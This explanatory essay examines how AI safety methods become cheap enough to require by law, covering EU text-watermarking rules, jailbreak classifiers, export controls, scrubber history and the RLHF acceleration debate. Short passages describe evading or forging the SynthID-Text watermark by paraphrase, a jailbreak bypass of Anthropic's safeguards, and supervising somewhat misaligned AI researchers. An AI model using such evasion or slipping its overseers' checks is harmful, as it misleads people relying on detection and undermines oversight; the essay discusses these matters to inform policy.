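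The August study in which Claude devised fixes for ten alignment failures had more success with a production-scale model, and it offers some evidence about who deserves the credit. According to Anthropic, 98 percent of the methods Claude proposed for sycophancy used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude refined the technique over many attempts, but people had done the earlier research. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let Claude choose the direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well.

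*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) reached a different conclusion about human direction, finding that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The results may differ because Claude was trying to raise scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen, while the October study asked agents to help create benchmarks. Once someone has defined success, as with a classifier's error rate, an agent can search for a cheaper way to achieve it. Deciding whether the measure captures the protection people need is harder to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on such questions, whether done by people or agents, will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so many studies that agree could be weaker evidence than they seem.

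### The failures that nobody publishes

The published record probably makes research look more productive than it is. A company has more reason to announce that its classifier now costs 1 percent than to describe a cheaper design that it abandoned. Suppose ten teams each spend $1 million trying to cut the cost of a safety method, and two achieve tenfold savings and publish. Readers would think each success cost $1 million, when the field spent $5 million per success. Anthropic's report that its April method failed at production scale is a useful exception, as are the disappointing results published on debate and sparse autoencoders.

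Selection also happens within a study. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it biases Claude's best score upwards. They scored roughly 150 methods. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50 and a typical measurement error of 5 points, the highest measured score would be about 63. Cunningham and colleagues used the same attacks to compare classifiers and to choose the best weights for combining them. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably made little difference to their probe's result.

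Most of the cost figures come from the companies that built the methods. DeepMind's experiments support Anthropic's finding that probes can do most of the screening, so the saving is probably not limited to one company's models. The size of the saving is harder to check. Outsiders can test a classifier by attacking it through the public service, but they can't measure its share of the compute without knowing how large the models are and how much traffic reaches each stage.

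## Do cheap safety methods get required by law?

Very few laws require developers to use a particular AI safety method. The clearest example is a European Union rule on marking the text, images, audio and video that AI systems generate. The rule mentions cost, and the usual method for text slows a model by less than 1 percent. But the EU settled on the rule before anyone had published a large commercial test of that method, and other methods with similarly low overhead remain voluntary.

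### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it as artificial. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other tools "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account "the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art".

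*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this paragraph. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, under a clause reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. According to European Commission guidance, the duty does not cover source code or very short outputs.

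Because the article refers to cost, the duty can become stricter without a new law. Suppose a reliable watermark made a service 30 percent more expensive. A provider could argue that the article required only a weaker one. If researchers then cut the added cost to 1 percent and competitors adopted the better watermark, that argument would be much harder to make. However, the article gives no figure for how much cost is too much.

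The Act doesn't name a technique either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, does name some. Companies that sign it agree to put an imperceptible watermark in ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, and to use both a watermark and signed metadata (information attached to the file) for images, audio and video. They may use another technique if they can prove it works at least as well, and smaller companies get simpler ways to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says the code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

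### How SynthID-Text marks a text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that changes only how the software randomly chooses the next token from the model's probabilities. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each token in the vocabulary. In one round, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The full method is a knockout tournament with many rounds, each using a different set of scores.

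Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" each a 50 percent chance of continuing a sentence about the weather. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" is chosen unless both candidates drawn are "overcast", so its chance rises to 75 percent. If the preceding four words were different, "overcast" might score higher instead. Averaged over all possible scores, each word still has a 50 percent chance.

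Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and average them over a whole text:

score = sum of the chosen tokens' scores in every round / (number of rounds × number of tokens)

Unmarked text averages about 0.5. With one round and choices like the one above, marked text averages 0.625, because the chosen word scores 1 three-quarters of the time when the two scores differ and half the time when they match. Over 20 choices, the average for unmarked text typically varies by about 0.11 by chance, which is almost as large as the 0.125 gap between marked and unmarked text. Over 200 choices it varies by only 0.035, so the gap is clear. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per token.

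The watermark increased the time Google's Gemma 7B took to generate a token by only 0.57 percent, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. A 500-token answer would take about 0.04 seconds longer. The extra calculation doesn't grow with the size of the model, so the percentage should be smaller for larger models.

Dathathri and colleagues also tested the watermark's effect on quality by adding it to the answers some users of Google's Gemini chatbot received. Across about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percent between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, which could easily be chance. People who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no significant preference. The watermark did make repeated answers to the same prompt less varied.

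Some of the watermark's low overhead in commercial use may come from making it harder to detect. To save time, many services have a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check. Dathathri and colleagues describe two ways to add the watermark to this process. One keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect, while the other keeps the watermark detectable but may slow the service.

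The watermark also works only where more than one next word would be suitable. If only one word is right, both candidates will be the same and the tournament leaves no evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Computer code often leaves little choice too. Larger models tend to put more of the probability on fewer words, and RLHF can also reduce variety, so improving a model may weaken its watermark.

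The main weakness of watermarking is deliberate evasion. Having another model paraphrase a text weakens the watermark, and a complete rewrite removes it. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. An attacker may also be able to forge one so that a person's writing appears to come from an AI system. The method therefore works worst against people trying to hide their use of AI, who account for much of the concern about AI-generated text.

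### Did the low cost come before the rule?

Watermarking text took little extra computing before the rule existed. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, an older method from that family slowed Gemma by only 0.26 percent. SynthID-Text slowed it more, but its marks were easier to detect.

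Evidence from a large service came later. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced its text watermark on 14 May, a month before the Act was signed. The paper with the Gemini results appeared in October, when Google also released the software for anyone to use (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Lawmakers therefore acted without proof that the method was cheap and harmless in commercial use, but they made the duty depend on cost and feasibility and gave companies two years to work out how to meet it.

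Low cost alone didn't get the method adopted everywhere. Google voluntarily put it into Gemini. Anthropic could have used the same free software from October 2024, but announced a version of it only in August 2026, citing compliance with the AI Act. By then, about 190 organisations had signed the code.

The European rule now affects users elsewhere, because Anthropic has no durable way to limit the watermark by region and so applies it worldwide. That decision would have been much harder if the watermark had added 20 percent to the cost of every answer. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists watermark support for older models, although on six of them the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings. Access to the text detector is still limited to approved organisations, including regulators, news media and researchers.

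Watermarking may have a drawback for users that the speed tests don't measure. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy or translate a release written by a person could end up with a document marked as AI-generated. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

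### What the rules for frontier models require

Laws aimed at the most capable models mostly leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a specific method. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, so the EU has made a form of red-teaming compulsory even though it is expensive.

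A separate EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its signatories commit to state-of-the-art evaluations and to safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse. A company can choose a different combination of safeguards if they are adequate for the risk. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

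California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", but the law sets no minimum level of protection. For example, it requires a developer to run a jailbreak classifier only if the developer has promised one in its framework.

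New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this ban with weaker duties, similar to California's, that take effect in January 2027. Neither state's law requires a method once its cost falls below some level. A cheap method could still enter these laws indirectly, if enough companies adopt it that it counts as a best practice.

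### Compulsory safeguards against sexual deepfakes

The strongest new requirement for safeguards covers a narrower danger. The July 2026 regulation bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

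The regulation's introduction, which explains the ban but doesn't create duties, lists refusal training, content classifiers and abuse detection among the possible measures. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Unlike Article 50(2), the ban doesn't mention implementation costs, though a provider could presumably raise them when arguing about what is "reasonable". If researchers develop a better classifier that other companies can afford, a provider that keeps its old one may no longer meet the standard.

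Political attention seems to have mattered more here than any fall in cost. The EU justified the ban by citing the spread of "nudification" apps, and the ban applied within five months of the regulation's adoption. In the same regulation, the EU postponed most of its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. One reason it gave was the lack of technical standards, without which companies would face much higher compliance costs.

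### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has also pressured a developer even though no law required particular safeguards. On June 12, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the government learned of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

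Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, then lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had added safeguards. That timing is consistent with the new classifier being the reason, but doesn't establish it. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refers to work with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and to agreement across the government, but the quoted passage doesn't mention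 a classifier.

The simple explanation is also harder to accept because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, a technical failure of the old safeguards doesn't fully explain an order that took the model away from every customer. When the controls ended, Anthropic also made several commitments, including earlier government access to new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. Any of these, or politics, could have influenced the decision to lift the controls. The headline of Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

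Before Anthropic introduced the new classifier, nobody had to show that it was worth the extra false refusals, and users had no formal way to object. A statute might have set a deadline, a test for the safeguard and a limit on false refusals, and these would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

Anthropic later asked for something like this. It wants the government to codify rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would suit Anthropic commercially, since its rivals would face the same costs. But Anthropic also cited a practical obstacle, the lack of an agreed way for developers and governments to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

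Its proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker must do and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on added capability, since much weaker models could produce the same results. With an agreed scale, a regulator could demand an immediate fix for a severe jailbreak and allow more time for a minor one.

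### What lawmakers might require next

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires safeguards on frontier models in general. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a government testing programme before release. The bill would not require any particular safeguard, and it lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law is in force.

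The EU can tighten its marking rule without starting again. The Commission must assess whether the code on AI-generated content is adequate, and it can impose common rules if it decides the code is not. It will also review the code at least every two years. A better watermark could then become the expected one, although companies could argue about its cost.

### Cheap methods that nobody has to use

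A comparison of several methods shows how loosely cost and legal duty are connected.

| Method | Indication of cost | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | 0.57% slower on Gemma 7B | The EU requires marking, and its voluntary code names watermarks |
| Jailbreak classifier that starts with a probe | About 1% more compute | An example in EU guidance, but no law specifically requires it |
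| Filtering out harmful DPO training pairs | Little extra computing | No specific duty |
| Red-teaming | About $260,000 of attackers' time for one version of Anthropic's classifiers | The EU requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | About 20% of the compute of the monitored models | No specific duty |

The watermark and the jailbreak classifier cost about the same, but a legal requirement for the watermark is easier to write. A regulator can generate a thousand texts, run the detector and count how many it recognises. For the classifier, the regulator would have to specify how long skilled attackers should try, which subjects they should cover and how many harmless requests the classifier may block.

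Someone also has to enforce the rule. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the marking rule, and up to €35 million or 7 percent for breaking the ban on sexual deepfakes. Those fines give companies a reason to adopt a cheap method that their customers never asked for. To enforce a rule on jailbreak classifiers, a regulator would need legal access to test the system before release and staff who could attack it. CAISI did such tests in June, but the standard Fable 5 had to meet was never made public.

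## Is it worth funding the research before anyone requires the method?

Jailbreak classifiers became cheap without any law requiring them, so the case for paying early to cut a method's cost has to rest on what happens later, when lawmakers want to act. The argument has three premises:

1. Expensive safety methods take years of research to become cheap.
2. Governments tend to pass strict safety rules after a disaster or a public scare, and the pressure to act soon fades.
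3. Lawmakers in a hurry choose from methods that already work at a price firms can bear.

If all three hold, research that starts after the disaster comes too late, and lawmakers settle for something weaker or do nothing.

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, comes close to making this argument in a 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He wants AI companies to take promising safety measures, fix their problems in-house until they are cheap and practical, and then get other companies to adopt them or regulators to require them. He compares this to solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete with coal. He also cites farm animal campaigns, in which food companies quickly pledged to buy only cage-free eggs after a few people protested, but only because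 the change was cheap. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and so has a large financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a related case for law in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and that no company has to keep them. Competitors could save money by switching theirs off. Amodei thinks it may soon be time for a targeted law on biological risks, partly because companies are learning what it is reasonable to require.

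The first premise is true of only some methods. Christiano began full-time work on RLHF in 2017 and planned to have a version for language models by mid-2018. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he calls that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic, and InstructGPT did not come out until 2022. The classifiers, by contrast, took about a year.

### How long would a rule have to wait?

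A simple model shows how much the speed of research matters. Suppose research cuts a method's overhead by the same fraction *d* every year. After *t* years, an initial overhead of *h*₀ has fallen to

*h* = *h*₀ × (1 − *d*)ᵗ

A rule becomes feasible once *h* is no higher than *L*, the most that firms and voters will accept. The wait is therefore

*t* = log(*h*₀ / *L*) / log(1 / (1 − *d*))

This estimate uses 5 percent overhead as the limit because Anthropic already accepts about that much on some models. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent in a year, a factor of about 23.7. Getting from 23.7 percent to 5 percent takes a 4.74-fold reduction, which at that pace would take log 4.74 / log 23.7, or 0.49 years. If a second method started at the same overhead but reduced it by only a tenth each year, it would be at 21.3 percent after one year and 19.2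 percent after two, and would take 14.8 years to reach 5 percent.

| Starting overhead | Pace | Wait for a 10% limit | Wait for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | Divided by 23.7 each year | 3 months | 6 months |
| 23.7% | Down a tenth each year | 8 years | 15 years |
| 100% | Divided by 23.7 each year | 9 months | 11 months |
| 100% | Down a tenth each year | 22 years | 28 years |

If a disaster made lawmakers willing to act for two years, researchers could start on the fast method the day after the disaster and finish with 18 months to spare. To finish the slow one in time, they would have to start almost 13 years before the disaster. So although the classifiers are the best evidence that research can cut costs, they are a poor example of why it must start early. Half a year without protection could still do great harm if the disaster were an attack with a biological weapon.

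The limit can also change. Raising it from 5 to 10 percent cuts more than six years from the research the slow method needs, and a frightening enough event might raise it that far without any help from researchers.

Real research progresses less smoothly than the model assumes. Anthropic's exchange classifier raised compute use by half before later versions reduced it. Nobody knows *d* in advance either, so a funder choosing between two methods that both add 23.7 percent to compute use would have to guess which one's overhead would fall faster.

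### The case of sulphur dioxide scrubbers

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which irritates the eyes, nose and throat and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it by passing a power station's exhaust through a material such as limestone, which binds the gas. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) used patents, research budgets, conference papers, operating records and interviews to work out what made scrubbers better and cheaper in the United States.

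The order of events only loosely supports the second premise, because the rule came so long after the crisis. Deadly smogs struck Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 and London in 1952. The American air pollution law of 1955 mostly paid for research, and Congress did not order national limits until 1970, 22 years after Donora.

The third premise is half right. The 1970 law required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality standards without considering whether they were affordable or technically feasible. But for new power stations, the agency also had to identify control technologies that were "adequately demonstrated". When the EPA issued its rule for new power stations in 1971, utilities went to court over whether scrubbers qualified. The EPA then sped up its research to prove that scrubbers worked at a tolerable cost, and public spending on the technology peaked in 1975,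 four years after the rule.

Early research alone achieved little. A London power station had a scrubber in 1926, and the US government had funded research since 1955, yet American power stations had only three commercial scrubbers in 1971. Inventors filed at most four relevant patents a year before the late 1960s, and at least 76 a year after 1970.

Taylor and colleagues also measured how well laws and public research spending each matched the ups and downs in patenting. They marked the years when inventors were probably responding to a law, or to the prospect of one. In a carefully filtered set of 1,237 patents, these years accounted for 64 percent of the variation, and public research spending accounted for almost none. In a broader set, these years accounted for 39 percent and public research spending for 4 percent.

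These figures probably understate what public research did. The researchers already knew the history when they marked the years, which improves the fit, and a public laboratory that shares its results may generate few patents. Taylor and colleagues describe a test plant that the EPA paid for in 1972 as key to the scrubbers now used around the world. The experts they interviewed also considered a government-funded conference essential, because utilities, manufacturers and researchers met there and exchanged practical advice.

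Costs fell mainly as companies installed and ran the equipment, gaining experience that no laboratory could have supplied. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Utilities learned to hire chemical engineers and train specialist operators. Each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled, the cost of running them fell by 17 percent. At that rate, halving the cost takes 3.7 doublings, or 13 times as much accumulated use.

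The cost of building a scrubber to do the same job halved over about twenty years, a 3.4 percent fall each year. That is far slower than the cost falls for the slow method in the model, but the government still required cleaner power stations.

Taylor and colleagues warn against a policy of "RD&D and wait", which funds research, development and demonstration but requires no results until the technology matures. They expect such a policy to delay improvements or leave other countries to make them. They recommend funding research and imposing a strict standard at the same time, then revising the standard every few years.

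### Do rules cost less than regulators expect?

If costs usually fall once a rule exists, lawmakers could require a method while it still looks too expensive. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost predictions with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly about pollution and safety at work. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only three.

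A rule's total cost can come in below the estimate because the rule achieved less than planned. For rules from the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, estimates of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. The larger errors were in how much pollution the rules would remove, because regulators misjudged what firms would have done anyway and some firms did not comply. If a regulator expects a rule on AI classifiers to cost the industry $100 million and it costs $60 million, developers may have found a cheaper classifier, or they may have left 40 percent of their traffic unchecked.

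Unit costs did turn out consistently lower than predicted for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Unexpected inventions seem to have been an important reason. In a 1999 version of the study, Harrington and colleagues give the example of ozone-damaging chemicals. When regulators estimated in 1986 what it would cost to phase them out, nobody had a commercial way to make the substitute that most new American cars used in their air conditioning from 1991.

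The 1999 version also suggests that delaying a rule can make an industry's cost forecast turn out too high. Firms protest that the rule will ruin them, the government postpones it, and engineers use the time to find a cheaper way to comply. If the rule had applied at once, the cost might have been close to the forecast. For AI, this is a reason to announce a requirement a year or two before it takes effect.

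### Must the rule come first?

Scrubbers are good evidence for critics who say that demand lowers costs and that the rule therefore has to come before the research. But inventors also respond to rules they only expect. One of the peaks in scrubber patents came in 1988, when Congress was considering a bill that never passed.

A company can also create this demand itself. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the company's safety policy puts its safety teams under the same pressure as its product teams, because a model that needs safeguards cannot earn revenue until they are ready. That kind of pressure existed before the cost of the classifiers fell, and no law imposed it. Power stations had no such reason to want scrubbers, since cleaning their exhaust did not help them sell more electricity.

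The EPA's trouble in court shows why some research has to come first. A regulator that must prove a technology works needs at least a few working examples. The objection is much stronger against a government that funds research for fifteen years with no plan to require the result.

### Waiting for AI to do the research

Karnofsky expects that a few months of work by roughly human-level AI systems could equal millions of person-years. If so, money spent on human researchers now buys very little. Suppose that three years from now, AI makes the slow method's progress ten times faster. Without any earlier work, the overhead would fall from 23.7 to 5 percent in about 18 months. Three years of human research beforehand would lower the initial overhead to 17.3 percent and shorten the wait by less than four months.

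Christiano likewise expects most effective safety work to happen once systems are closer to being dangerous, because researchers can then study real examples of failures such as deception. He still defends starting early, arguing that researchers learn more about hard problems after building a basic solution and seeing where it fails.

The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up every part of the work, including the hundreds of hours people spend attacking a new classifier. Developers also need methods for supervising AIs that do research before they hand the research over to them. Karnofsky's scenario relies on fairly simple measures to get useful work from somewhat misaligned systems. The objection is therefore strongest against early spending on routine savings, such as a smaller classifier or a faster training algorithm.

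### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Some critics object to making safety methods cheaper. RLHF made language models more useful as well as better behaved, and more useful products attract investment, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Christiano estimated that early work on RLHF and language models, from 2017 to 2020, brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka put its influence at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of that to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good language models had become. Christiano thought training on well-written example conversations would have had much the same effect.

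The longer exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* narrowed the gap. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that as plausible and guessed that it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought each of these dollars would speed up progress three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of the money would go directly towards general AI. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that it looked commercially unviable. That would be evidence that RLHF mattered a great deal, but the account of Bing's training was a guess.

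All these numbers are guesses, and the disagreement depends on what would have happened without Christiano's early work on RLHF. If other researchers would soon have developed it anyway, his work did little to speed up AI, but it also did little for safety. Anyone who claims that starting early had a large benefit also has to accept that it brought the side effects sooner.

The objection applies less to jailbreak classifiers, because they do not make a model more capable. They can still make a release happen sooner if a lack of safeguards is delaying it, as Joseph describes. Whether that is bad depends on how well the safeguards work and what the company would have done without them.

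### Weak methods and legal standards

A cheap method that gives poor protection could become the legal standard because it was ready first. Something like this happened with an American rule on lead in workplaces. Regulators expected firms to install equipment that would keep lead out of the air, but most firms relied on respirators and other protective gear. This gave workers some protection, but the air in the plants was still heavily contaminated years later.

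A strict standard can prevent this. In the early 1970s, power companies could meet the rules by burning low-sulphur coal or by washing some of the sulphur out of coal before burning it, and coal-cleaning patents grew quickly. Commercial cleaning removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur. In 1979 the EPA required new plants to cut sulphur emissions by 70 to 90 percent, and coal-cleaning patents collapsed. Inventors turned to scrubbers, including cheaper dry ones that removed 80 to 90 percent.

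The form of the rule also matters. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) found that requiring scrubbers encouraged inventions that made them cheaper to run. Popp found little evidence that patents from before 1990 helped scrubbers remove more pollution, but patents from the 1990s, when plants could trade permits, did help. Taylor and colleagues give trading less credit, because most of the improvement in scrubbers' performance came before it began. Operating experience, which patents do not record, might explain both findings.

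A law that told AI developers to "use a classifier" would encourage them to use the cheapest one available, even a probe that misses attacks in long prompts. If the law instead set limits on successful attacks and false refusals, developers would have a reason to cut costs without weakening protection. Lawmakers could tighten those limits as methods improved.

### Where early money helps most

A large AI company that already uses a classifier needs no outside funding to make it cheaper. If the company spends $1 billion a year on running its models, cutting the classifier's overhead from 23.7 to 1 percent saves $227 million a year. Anthropic's later classifiers took roughly seven person-years of research. Even at $1 million per person-year, the savings would cover that research in about two weeks, not counting the cost of testing.

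That incentive does not exist while a method is too expensive for anyone to use. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought it impractical to train AI on costly human judgements, so they were not interested in the problems that would come after. Outside funding is most useful at that stage, when it can turn an idea that looks hopeless into a version that someone might deploy. After that, customers, company policies or an expected law can give companies a reason to pay for much of the remaining research.

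Among the methods that are still expensive, debate fits this description fairly well. Progress on debate is slow and few companies need it yet, but researchers can measure how well it works on questions with known answers. For sparse autoencoders, the first grants should probably fund better ways to measure their quality. Money can do less for readable reasoning, where a rule that binds every developer may help more than further research.

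Independent testing is another good candidate for funding, because rival companies have little reason to pay for results that everyone can use. The EPA's test plant gave the whole industry evidence about which scrubbers worked. A public laboratory could do the same for AI safeguards by attacking them on several companies' models and publishing their costs, false refusals and failures. A regulator could then use the results as evidence in court if a developer argued that a required level of protection was not achievable.
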